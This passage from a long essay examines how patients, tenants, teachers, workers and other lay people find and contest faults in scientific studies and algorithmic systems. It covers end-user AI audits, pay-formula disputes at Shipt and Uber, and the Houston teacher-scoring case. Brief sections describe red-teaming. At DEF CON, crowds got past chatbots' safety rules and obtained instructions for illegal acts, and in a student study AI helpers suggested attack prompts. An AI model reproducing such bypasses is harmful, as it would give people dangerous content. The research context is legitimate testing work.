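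The tenant score in Massachusetts supports the critics. A company that decides to predict "lease performance" is making a choice that is both technical and political, and no committee could divide it between statisticians and voters. But the critics' objection offers little help when people agree on the question and disagree on the answer. Collins and Evans are more useful there, though they concede that they can say almost nothing about how to decide which fields of experience are relevant. They also don't explain how living with a problem could enable someone to find a mistake in a specialist's work.

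### How patients can find a flaw in a trial

The philosopher Chloé de Canson offers an explanation in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science* (2025). She coined the term "extitutional science" for organized lay criticism that tries to correct professional scientists' methods from outside. Unlike community scientists, these critics don't mainly aim to produce their own findings.

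She starts from the premise that data never settle a question by themselves. Researchers also rely on background assumptions, for example that a questionnaire measures what a drug is supposed to improve. If everyone in a field shares a false assumption, someone has to challenge it, because collecting more data in the same way won't expose it.

To do that, a critic must know how the researchers work. When no effective treatment appears, patients have a motive to find out. They can do so because scientific norms require researchers to publish their methods, and patient groups teach one another to understand them.

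A critic also needs knowledge of the illness from outside the disputed research. One patient's experience is not enough, because she can't tell which of her symptoms are typical. A group that compares many cases can work out which symptoms are common, which are rare and in what order they tend to appear. Critics with both kinds of knowledge can see where the research doesn't match the illness. For example, early AIDS trials banned participants from taking other medicines. Patients knew that people with AIDS were dying of infections, so they could see, without knowing more virology than the virologists, that the trials tested drugs under conditions sensible patients would avoid.

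De Canson's other main example is long COVID and myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME), a related chronic illness. Researchers in several prominent drug trials judged success by how tired patients said they felt. But many of these patients have post-exertional malaise, in which too much activity makes them much sicker, often after a delay and sometimes permanently, so they cope by doing less.

A fatigue score can mislead researchers. Suppose a patient can walk for 10 minutes a day without a relapse, and she rates her fatigue at 6 out of 10. A drug raises her limit to 40 minutes, so she walks for 40 minutes, gets as tired as before and rates her fatigue at 6 again. The researchers record no benefit, although she can now get to the shops.

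Patient groups want researchers to use questionnaires such as FUNCAP, which asks what happens to people after they do various activities. Sick and healthy researchers developed it together, with comments from thousands of patients. De Canson knows of only one trial in this group of illnesses that uses it, and the sponsor is a nonprofit funded largely by patients and those close to them. She has co-written a paper on these outcome measures, so she is a party to the dispute. She doesn't name any drug that failed on a fatigue scale and then succeeded on a better one. The patients have found a real weakness in fatigue scales, but it is unknown how many useful treatments trials have missed because of it.

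Finally, she argues that researchers rarely accept such criticism on their own. If they did, patients would not have had to organize. She doubts that learning the language is enough and, like Schulman, gives more weight to protest than Epstein does. She concludes that someone has to make it harder for researchers to ignore the critics than to answer them.

Scientists compete for publications and grants, so de Canson proposes that journals and funders appoint extitutional scientists as reviewers, with the power to help block a paper, a grant or a trial. The *British Medical Journal* already asks patients to review papers. She accepts that such reviewers might not represent other patients, or might stray beyond what they know, so she suggests that editors enforce only criticisms that rest on the group's collective experience. However, editors and funders would be choosing the critics, and they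 belong to the institutions that resisted the criticism. De Canson expects them to learn by trial and error who is competent, but they might just as easily come to favour reviewers who are agreeable.

### When organized dissent is wrong

Shared experience has also led people into serious error. De Canson mentions that ACT UP's San Francisco chapter came to include AIDS denialists, who rejected the evidence that HIV causes AIDS, and that such groups may include people living with the disease. Denialism did great harm in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki took it seriously. An opinion piece on AIDSTruth describes how his policies denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV. *Expertise in Political Contexts* (Caudill, 2020) discusses the work of the sociologist Martin Weinel, who calls disputes that only look like live scientific disagreements "counterfeit scientific controversies".

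De Canson replies that denialists and most antivaccination activists fall outside her definition, because they don't engage thoroughly with the research or share its standards. That description is fair, but it gives an editor or a judge little help in identifying them, because denialists can cite papers too, and many believe they are the ones upholding scientific standards. Credentials aren't enough to identify them either. Some scientists denied that HIV causes AIDS, and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism spread after doctors published a paper in *The Lancet* in 1998, which the journal later retracted.

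The claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism shows how a group can pool honest observations and reach a false conclusion. Children get this vaccine at about the age when parents often first notice signs of autism. Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 children receive it, and that 1 in 100 develops autism whether vaccinated or not. Then 900 vaccinated children and 100 unvaccinated children develop autism. If a tenth of the 900 first show signs in the month after the injection, 90 families can truthfully report that the signs appeared soon after the vaccine. A support group that collected these reports would see a pattern even though the vaccine had no effect. To find the mistake, the group would have to compare the rates of autism, which are 1 percent in both vaccinated and unvaccinated children. But parents who meet because their children have autism don't meet the other 99,000 families. Researchers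 have compared the rates in very large numbers of children and found no link.

The Woburn parents started from a similar position, having met because their children had leukemia. But they sought a comparison between children with more and less exposure to the water, which could have proved them wrong. The long COVID patients' claim needs less testing of this kind. They say a questionnaire misses what they can and can't do, and their experience bears directly on that, whereas living with AIDS doesn't show someone which microbe causes it.

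It also matters whether experts have tested the disputed belief in the setting at hand. In Cumbria, they assumed that what was true of clay soils would be true there too. AIDS researchers borrowed their rules about the use of other medicines from other fields, and researchers new to long COVID used familiar fatigue scales. None of these groups had checked whether their assumptions held in the new setting. By contrast, scientists had directly tested many times whether HIV causes AIDS. Outsiders' criticism therefore deserves the most attention when specialists are new to a problem.

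Collins and Evans point out that most people who dismiss cold fusion, a supposed source of cheap nuclear energy, can't judge the physics. They know only that scientists tried it and concluded it didn't work, which is usually good enough. That kind of knowledge would have been a poor guide to AIDS trials in 1988, when the specialists were divided.

A group's response to unwelcome evidence is another clue. Leading AIDS activists came to accept the placebos they had once called unethical. When researchers found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many campaigners shifted the blame to a preservative used in other vaccines, and then to the number of vaccines children receive. An outsider can see this difference without scientific training, though it may take years to emerge.

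### How the argument applies to AI

People affected by AI systems often have the knowledge of outcomes that de Canson's argument requires. A tenant knows whether she has paid her rent, and a student knows whether she wrote the essay that a detector labeled machine-written. Pooling this knowledge is harder than it was for patients. Applicants rejected by the same software seldom meet, and some never learn that software was involved. The agency in Somerville could pool its clients' experience, but like the parents in the vaccine example, it saw only one side of the comparison. Also, when a landlord rejects someone, nobody finds out whether she would have paid him, a problem that patients don't face.

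Learning how the system works is usually the greater obstacle. De Canson can assume that scientists publish their methods, but deployers have no such norm. A deployer may not know the method, as Metropolitan did not, and the developer may treat it as a trade secret. Critics can then say that a result was wrong but not which assumption produced it, whereas the Cumbrian farmers could see the fences.

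Her argument also assumes that critics and experts want the same thing. Patients and researchers both want a treatment that works, but a landlord with plenty of applicants may be content to turn away several good tenants to avoid one bad one. He will defend those rejections as caution even if the tenants call them errors. More evidence won't resolve this disagreement because, as Wynne would expect, it is about what the score is for. The tenants then need a standard from elsewhere, such as a law against discrimination.

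Being right and being influential are different things, as South Africa's AIDS policy showed, and a group that met only the last two of these candidate conditions could be influential and mistaken:

- The critics can learn enough about how the system works to say what is wrong with it.
- They have pooled the experience of many people and compared it with cases that could prove them wrong.
- They can point to a standard that the deployer accepts or the law imposes.
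- They, or an ally, can put the claim in terms that specialists recognize.
- Ignoring them would cost the deployer something it cares about, such as money, cooperation or its reputation.

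## Can people without AI training find faults in AI systems?

People often find faults in AI systems without anyone asking them to look. In 2020 some Twitter users suspected that the site's software for cropping pictures favored white faces. They posted tall images with a white man at one end and a Black man at the other, to see which face the preview would keep. Others repeated the test with different pictures and argued about what the results meant. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes users finding flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools in much the same way. In 2021 Hong Shen and colleagues named this "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users notice something odd, guess at the cause and test the guess together.

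Twitter took the suspicion seriously enough to hold a public contest in 2021 to find bias in its cropping algorithm. But posts like these can't show how common a fault is, because people rarely share the pictures that come out fine. A hundred alarming examples could come from a system that fails often, or from one that fails rarely and has millions of users.

### How one person's ratings can test a whole system

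In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, the end-user audit, which is led by people without technical training who use an algorithm or are affected by it. Their tool, IndieLabel, was built to audit software that scores online comments for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely a comment is to offend people. A user rates a small sample of comments and IndieLabel estimates how she would rate the rest, so she can test her suspicion that the scores are wrong without reading thousands of comments.

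It does this by collaborative filtering, a method that online shops also use to recommend products. The program already holds ratings from many other people, and it gives more weight to those who agreed with her on the sample. In a simplified, invented case with two earlier raters, she agreed with Ana on 90 percent of the comments and with Ben on 40 percent. On a comment she hasn't seen, Ana gave a toxicity rating of 4 and Ben gave 1. The estimate of her own rating is

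(0.9 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 3.1

If the software under audit gave the comment a rating of 0.5, the program records a large disagreement. After it has checked every comment, it can sort the disagreements by topic. She might then see that the software is consistently lenient about insults to disabled people, read some of the comments to make sure, and write a report.

Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training audit a widely used toxicity model. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, and others that had received less attention. For example, the model flagged people's use of slurs that their own communities had reclaimed.

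The method is weakened by its reliance on guesses about what the user thinks, which make up most of the "ratings". The guesses are least accurate for a user whose views are unlike anyone else's in the pool, and she may be the person with a new objection. Disagreeing with the software also doesn't show that a user is right, so she still has to argue that her judgment is better.

### Two thousand people at DEF CON

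Companies have also invited large crowds to attack their models. Deliberately trying to make a system misbehave is called red-teaming. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers did this in 2023 to chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. They got past the chatbots' safety rules and obtained instructions for illegal acts, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*

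The event did not establish how often ordinary users run into such failures, because a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible. It also provided little evidence about laypeople, since the crowd included experienced hackers. Without a matched group of professional testers, nobody could tell whether the public had found anything that the companies' own staff would have missed. Several studies published in 2026 are much smaller but show in more detail what people notice and overlook.

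### What users are well placed to notice

Some faults are visible only to someone who knows what the user wanted. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tested a way to record such faults. They gave 26 college students in the northeastern United States a browser extension with a short form and asked them to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks. When students thought a conversation was worth reporting, good or bad, they described it, said what it was for and how it had gone, rated it from 1 to 5, and attached a link to the transcript.

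The students sent in 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. Two researchers read all 194 and counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own note or rating showed that the goal had not been met. By that standard, 45 conversations failed, about 23 percent, although the average rating was 4.19. One student needed 16 follow-up exchanges and noted that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate, but still rated the conversation a 4. A company that looked only at ratings would have counted it as a success. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for single exchanges, so a long conversation may mean that the user is having trouble rather than that they are interested.

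The most common failure (15 cases) was ChatGPT answering a different question from the one the student meant. Only seven cases involved factual errors, which is probably an undercount because a student who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23 percent is not a general failure rate. They had less control over the audit than the term "end-user audit" suggests, since the researchers wrote the form and sorted the failures. Nobody compared the students' reports with an expert evaluation.

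Teachers in Hawai'i caught AI errors that require local knowledge to notice. Public schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers are adopting AI quickly. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held on O'ahu in March 2025 with 22 public-school educators. The researchers gave a short talk on AI and its biases, showed the teachers material from ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked them to sketch tools for checking it.

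One item was a math puzzle about children picking pineapples outside Honolulu. Several teachers objected that pineapples didn't represent them and recalled the plantations of the colonial period. Another teacher had used ChatGPT to organize traditional stories for her class and noticed that it had confused two tales about Maui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun. Her students had to learn these stories to meet state standards. Teachers also thought an AI-generated picture of a modern Hawaiian classroom looked like one from the 1980s. It showed no white children, although one teacher estimated that they made up about 30 percent of her school.

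The teachers' ideas for tools drew on the same knowledge. Some wanted to see who had written a source and who had taught that author. Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary from one teller to another, so these teachers judge a version more by its lineage than by comparing it with a single correct text. A standard fact-checking program would be of little use to them because it looks for one right answer.

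Experience can also draw attention to decisions that developers made before they built anything. At a 2025 Queer in AI workshop, 16 queer people spent 90 minutes examining four kinds of AI system, including a therapy chatbot for queer youth and software that removes sexually explicit images from social media. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, who report the workshop in *Queering the Audits* (2026), gave participants a worksheet that divided harms into four types: what a system shows people, what behavior it encourages, whom it connects or separates, and what terms it imposes on users. It also had questions for each stage of development, such as whose data the developers had included.

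The group that examined image removal thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit". If the definition treats the bodies of drag performers or transgender people as sexual, the software will remove their pictures no matter how accurately it applies the definition. The group that examined the therapy chatbot suspected that the chatbot would learn past therapists' prejudices from its training transcripts. But they pointed out that a young person with no safe way to see a sympathetic therapist might be better off with the chatbot than without it.

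These participants worked in fields such as computer vision, language processing and AI policy, so they weren't laypeople in the usual sense, though none had trained as an auditor. They had half an hour to analyze a written description of a type of system, not a product they could test. All four groups traced harms to the way developers had defined the problem and collected the data, but the worksheet had asked every group about those stages. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the agreement. They also say they can't show that their participants found anything a technical audit would have missed, because they had no audit of the same systems for comparison.

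*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) describes work with 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. They discussed two systems. One was SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other was a prototype that analyzes young children's speech to assess their bonds with their caregivers. Participants named effects that standard lists of AI harms leave out. Some of these didn't seem to have occurred to the developers, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). Participants wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and asked for a third option when neither "pass" nor "fail" fitted.

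### What they overlook

People can miss an obvious fault in a system they have come to trust. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues ran three two-and-a-half-hour workshops with 21 people, most of them under 35, recruited at the University of Glasgow. The researchers built their own Wikipedia search engine so they could control its results. Participants first practised by checking TikTok against a European law on online platforms.

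They then searched for "famous doctor" with two ranking methods. The older method matched words and returned mostly irrelevant pages. The newer one, a neural network, took account of meaning and returned mostly biographies of doctors. On a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, the older method scored 0.09 and the newer one scored 1, the maximum. Participants noticed that the doctors were mostly men and mostly European, which this measure does not cover. This is only limited evidence that they found a fault experts would miss, because the measure is only meant to capture relevance, and specialists have other measures for how much exposure a ranking gives to different groups.

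For the last task, the researchers tampered with the search results for "Tylenol" by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for Helen Keaney. This moved her biography from its usual 17th place into the top five. Although the participants were there to audit the search engine, they at first accepted the list as genuine. They questioned the entry only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look closely at each result. Rezk and colleagues think the newer method's earlier success had made people less watchful. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness could have had the same effect. No specialists tried the task, and they might have been fooled too.

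Members of an affected community don't always see what is wrong with an AI system's output. Some of the teachers in Hawai'i saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. In one workshop, participants had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't tell that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. Many teachers in the state have recently moved there from the mainland. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest a system in which anyone can flag a doubtful output, and someone who knows the culture better reviews it.

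Jackson and colleagues tried to measure how much people miss. They recruited 110 people online, showed them a video about bias in AI and excluded anyone who then failed a short quiz. Participants also studied a worked example in which a fictional social worker audited a hiring system. Each then judged up to three government systems from a set of 13, which included software for allocating housing and for detecting immigration fraud. They rated the risk of a mistake and picked the groups it might harm.

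The researchers compared these answers with their own. About 81 percent of the time, participants picked at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they found only about half of those groups. They usually recognized risks related to race or national origin, but they recognized risks related to age 43 percent of the time and risks to parents 29 percent of the time.

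Participants gave higher risk ratings to systems that the researchers considered more harmful, but the relationship was weak. Each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale went with an average increase of 0.14 points in the participants' rating, so the most and least harmful systems would differ by little more than half a point on the participants' own five-point scale. Jackson and colleagues call the severity scores "expert-coded", but they assigned the scores themselves, and participants may sometimes be right when they disagree with the researchers.

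### What developers can do with a report

None of these studies reports that a deployer changed its system as a result, and most could not have led to such a change. Rezk and colleagues audited a search engine they had built themselves, and the Queer in AI group examined general types of system. The workshops in Hawai'i produced designs for auditing tools rather than a completed audit. Ojewale and colleagues report no response from OpenAI, and the university's account of the SPARRA workshops mentions no change by NHS Scotland. Campaigns that have changed a deployer's conduct have usually applied pressure as well as listing faults.

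Some developers want non-experts to help find faults in their AI systems. *WeAudit* (2025) describes interviews with seven industry developers, all of whom were already paying people on crowdsourcing sites to test their AI products. The project produced a tool that guides users through an audit of an image generator. Park and colleagues report that, in a trial lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and developers said they could act on the reports.

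Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI for online shopping. The specialists wanted to know what testers had tried without success as well as what had worked, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the problem. They can't judge how urgent a problem is from a single striking failure. They need a failure rate, which requires counting the cases in which nothing went wrong too.

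### From anecdote to evidence

Measurement was the daunting part for the volunteers who discussed SPARRA. They did better when the researchers gave them step-by-step prompts and examples of measures others had used.

Suppose a tenants' group keeps hearing that a landlord's screening software rejects people with housing vouchers. The group first has to turn the complaint into a question it can answer with data, such as whether the software rejects voucher holders more often than other applicants with similar debts and incomes. Then it has to list applicants before anyone knows the outcome, so that its sample isn't mostly people the software rejected.

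The group follows 100 applicants with vouchers and 100 without. The software rejects 15 of the first group and 10 of the second. A rate of 15 percent is half as high again as 10 percent, which sounds damning. But if the software treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. The group needs more cases, and a standard formula shows roughly how many:

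n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of applicants needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if there is no real difference, the test will wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. This means that if the rates really are 10 and 15 percent, the test will detect the difference 80 percent of the time. For these rates,

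n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 682

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 686, so the group should plan for about 690 applicants with vouchers and 690 without. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Rejection rates | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% and 15% | about 690 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |

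The community agency in Somerville that joined Mary Louis's lawsuit had worked with 29 voucher holders in one year. At that rate, it would take about two years to meet 60 of them and almost 24 years to meet 690. A small organization can therefore document a very large disparity by itself, but it has to pool records with others to find a moderate one. Finding no significant difference in 100 cases doesn't show that the software is fair, because a study of that size would usually miss a gap of five points.

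Even a significant difference doesn't show that the software penalizes vouchers, since voucher holders may also have more debt. An auditor with black-box access can control for such differences by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a voucher. This usually takes far fewer cases, although these tests can also miss problems.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In the ChatGPT study, the gap between 30 and 12 percent is large enough to pass this kind of test, but all 194 conversations came from just 25 students. A few students who ask many follow-up questions and are hard to please could account for much of the gap. For the same reason, a tenants' group shouldn't count ten applications from one person as ten independent cases.

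### Help from AI assistants

Anyone can now ask an AI assistant to do this calculation, or to write a program that submits test applications and analyzes the results, so a tenants' group might no longer need a programmer or statistician. The closest evidence on whether this works is about a simpler task, finding prompts that make a chatbot fail.

In February 2026, Park and colleagues had 71 students in a course at an American university attack a chatbot that recommended products to shoppers. Most had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested prompts, such as a message from a shopper asking which supplements to buy in place of medication their mother can't afford. After the conversation, a second helper pointed out possible failures and a third drafted a report. The students could change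 or reject anything the helpers produced.

With the helpers, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and they tried a wider range of strategies. The prompts they wrote themselves during the assisted session also worked more often than those from the unassisted session, so some students may have learned from the suggestions. But only 30 students did better with the helpers. Six did worse, and the other 35 never broke the chatbot in either session.

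The helpers were less useful for judging what the students had found. The second helper reported a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts (89 percent), but Park and colleagues counted only 51 attempts as successful. Most of the 275 must have been either false alarms or failures of a kind that the student wasn't looking for. Yet the students recorded the same type of failure as the helper in 96 percent of these cases, and they submitted 150 of the 160 reports without changing a word. One student admitted that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A developer who received these reports would be reading mostly the helpers' opinions under the students' names, which defeats the purpose of asking people for their own judgment.

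The study did not ask students to write test scripts or analyze data, and direct evidence is still lacking on whether laypeople can do this reliably with an AI assistant. Current assistants can write the code, but a program may run without errors while comparing the wrong groups, and a user who can't read it may not notice. She can catch some mistakes by first running the program on made-up data for which she knows the answer. With 690 applicants in each group, it should report a clear difference if 69 are rejected in one group and 104 in the other, and no difference if 69 are rejected in both. This check won't show whether she collected her cases badly, but she can think about that without knowing how to program.

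Who makes the assistant also matters. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the shopping chatbot and all the helpers ran on versions of Google's Gemini. A model that writes a pineapple puzzle may also fail to flag one as a fault when checking. A company that supplies the assistant can usually see what its users type, so a group that audits the company with its own product may reveal what it plans to test. The company can also change or withdraw the assistant halfway through an audit.

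Using a rival company's model reduces these problems, though models trained on much the same text may miss the same things. Another option is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computer. This would also suit the teachers in Hawai'i, some of whom feared that outsiders would misuse cultural material they put online. But running such a model takes equipment and some skill, which a small community group may not have.

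Whichever model they use, auditors can have people judge a random sample of the responses before seeing the assistant's verdicts. The students in Park and colleagues' study saw the verdicts first. If a few of them had judged 50 of the 310 responses without seeing the verdicts, they would probably have noticed that the assistant reported failures far too often.

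## How have affected people forced AI deployers to change?

The volunteers in those studies could describe a fault but could not make anyone fix it. Teachers, delivery workers, drivers and students had more at stake, because formulas had already determined their ratings, pay, jobs or grades. Some of these formulas were plain statistics that few people would now call AI. But like Mary Louis, the rejected tenant in Massachusetts, anyone disputing them had to work out what the system did and find someone who could hold the deployer accountable.

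### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, a statistical method that tries to estimate how much a teacher has added to students' test scores. US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the calculation. SAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far the figure might be off by chance. In simplified form:

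index = (students' average growth − state average growth) ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Suppose two teachers' students both fall 3 points short of the state average. If the standard error is 2 for the first teacher and 1.2 for the second, their indexes are −1.5 and −2.5, and only the second gets the lowest rating. She may simply have taught more students, making her estimate more certain. An expert for the teachers pointed out that indexes of −1.99 and −2.01 are practically the same but led to different ratings.

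In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of test-based ratings, writes that Houston terminated 221 teachers in one year over their scores (Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). The court documents support a more cautious account, in which the union identified twelve members who lost long-term contracts this way and the district approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers.

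Some teachers distrusted the scores because they contradicted everything else they knew about their work. Daniel Santos had won awards for his teaching but received a rating of "ineffective". Teachers also argued that the method disadvantaged those who taught high-achieving students or English learners. High achievers have little room to improve because they already score near the top of the test.

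In 2014 the union and a group of teachers sued. They asked for the program and the data behind it, but the district replied that these were SAS's trade secrets and that it did not have them. The district had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. Two academics, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Jesse Rothstein, testified for the teachers, and two equally prominent researchers testified for the district. Rothstein got far more access to the code than any teacher could have, but still could not reproduce the scores.

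That failure helped the teachers more than any criticism of the formula did. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge, ruled that their claim to a fair hearing could go to trial. A public employer that wants to fire a teacher under contract has to give her enough detail for her to show any error, and Houston's teachers could not tell whether SAS had done its calculations correctly. Smith relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests, and the controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed.

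He was also struck by the district's explanation for not recalculating a faulty score. To correct one teacher's information, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all teachers, which might have changed all the others' scores. A teacher therefore could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was a bad measure because it was biased, unstable and at odds with other measures of good teaching. Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal. Rothstein had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. That was enough to meet the legal standard, so the court never decided how good the formula was.

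The two sides settled that October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, an account by the national union, AFT, the district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test, and to set up a panel of staff and administrators to advise on evaluations. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. Loewus (2017) notes in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that Houston had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. But the district had told the court that it was considering value-added models again, including EVAAS, so without the settlement it could have fired teachers over scores they could not test.

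### Shipt's new pay formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the price of the goods, a rule that anyone could check. In 2020 it began to replace this with a formula that considered factors such as distance and shopping time. Shipt said the new formula was fairer but did not publish it. Many workers thought they were earning less.

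*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how Shipt workers checked the effect of a new pay rule on their earnings. The app showed workers their past orders but had no way to export them. Organizers working with Coworker.org, a nonprofit that supports workers' campaigns, collected screenshots and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a chatbot to automate this. Workers texted it their screenshots, and it replied with their average pay and what they would have earned under the old rule.

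One order in the data was for $187.55 of groceries, and Shipt paid the worker $14.00 before the tip. Under the old rule she would have received

5 + 0.075 × 187.55 ≈ $19.07

so the change cost her about $5. Calacci could do this for every order paid under the new formula. Since he was comparing each payment with an exact figure, he did not need the hundreds of matched cases that a tenants' group would need to detect a modest difference in rejection rates.

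After removing unreliable records, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. On average, workers earned 57 cents more per order under Shipt's new formula. But about 41 percent of them earned less, and half of those lost at least a tenth of their pay per order. These workers tended to earn less week after week, so a few bad orders alone don't explain their losses. Shipt could truthfully have announced that average pay in this group had gone up, even though many of the workers had taken a pay cut.

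The 140 workers, out of a workforce of about 200,000, were volunteers recruited largely through organizers' posts. Workers who suspected a pay cut were probably more likely to send in their records, so the share of all Shipt workers who lost pay may have been smaller than the share in the sample. The title of the campaign's own report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, omits this qualification. Even so, sampling bias cannot explain the cuts that appear in individual workers' records.

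Shipt workers in Birmingham, Alabama, went on strike on October 15, 2020, and demanded to know how the company's pay formula worked. Calacci and Pentland record no concession by Shipt. The arithmetic was clearer than in any other case here, but the workers had no one to appeal to. Changing an unpublished pay formula for independent contractors broke no obvious law, and customers were still receiving their groceries.

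The workers also remained dependent on their ally at MIT. Calacci and Pentland wanted organizers to be able to use the chatbot without researchers, but when they published, no group had done so. They call this a major weakness of the project.

### Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola could use European data protection law, which lets people ask an organization for the data it holds about them and, in some cases, for the logic behind an automated decision. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, which cost them much of their income (WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023)), and they wanted to know what they had supposedly done. Other drivers wanted to know how the apps assigned rides, set prices and rated them. Drivers also asked Ola for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it used for each of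 them, according to WageIndicator.

The drivers, who were mostly British, sued in Amsterdam because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. Their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain and analyze their data, and with Anton Ekker, a lawyer who specializes in data cases. The work required technical as well as legal skill. Calacci and Pentland report that in one dispute over a closed account, Worker Info Exchange obtained a driver's location records and compared them with the activity on his phone.

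The first rulings, in March 2021, were mixed. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognized such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). But it accepted Uber's position that people, not software alone, had decided to close the accounts. A driver who has seen only a message on his phone can hardly disprove that. The drivers' side objected that the court had put too much of the burden of proof on workers, the transport news site Pitane Blue reported.

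In April 2023 the appeal court largely took the drivers' side. It found that Uber's human review had been little more than symbolic in some of these cases. It also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. The companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)).

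Uber then gave two of the drivers explanations that a court found inadequate. In October 2023 the court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the union ADCU, adds that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information. The same court was satisfied with what Uber had told a third driver (Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023)). This is close to accountability as Bovens defines it, since the court examined each explanation and penalized Uber for the inadequate ones.

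The Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber €10 million, partly for giving drivers their data in a form that was hard to use (*UBER*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case). None of this required Uber to change how it detects fraud. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a chapter on the Uber and Ola cases, treats the lawsuits as part of a wider struggle by platform workers. That seems the right way to judge them, because the drivers won information, which is useful mainly for what they do next.

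### The dispute over Uber's pay algorithm

Drivers next examined their pay. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Drivers complained that they were earning less and could no longer predict what a trip would bring in. Worker Info Exchange and researchers at the University of Oxford spent two years investigating, using concerns and hypotheses supplied by drivers and organizers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) audited about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained their records through data-access requests. After the change, drivers' hourly pay fell, Uber's share of the fares rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

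These drivers are also volunteers, and comparing pay before and after a change cannot rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. But records of 1.5 million trips are a far better basis for a complaint than anything Shipt's workers had. Because the records came from Uber, the company cannot easily dismiss them as misread screenshots.

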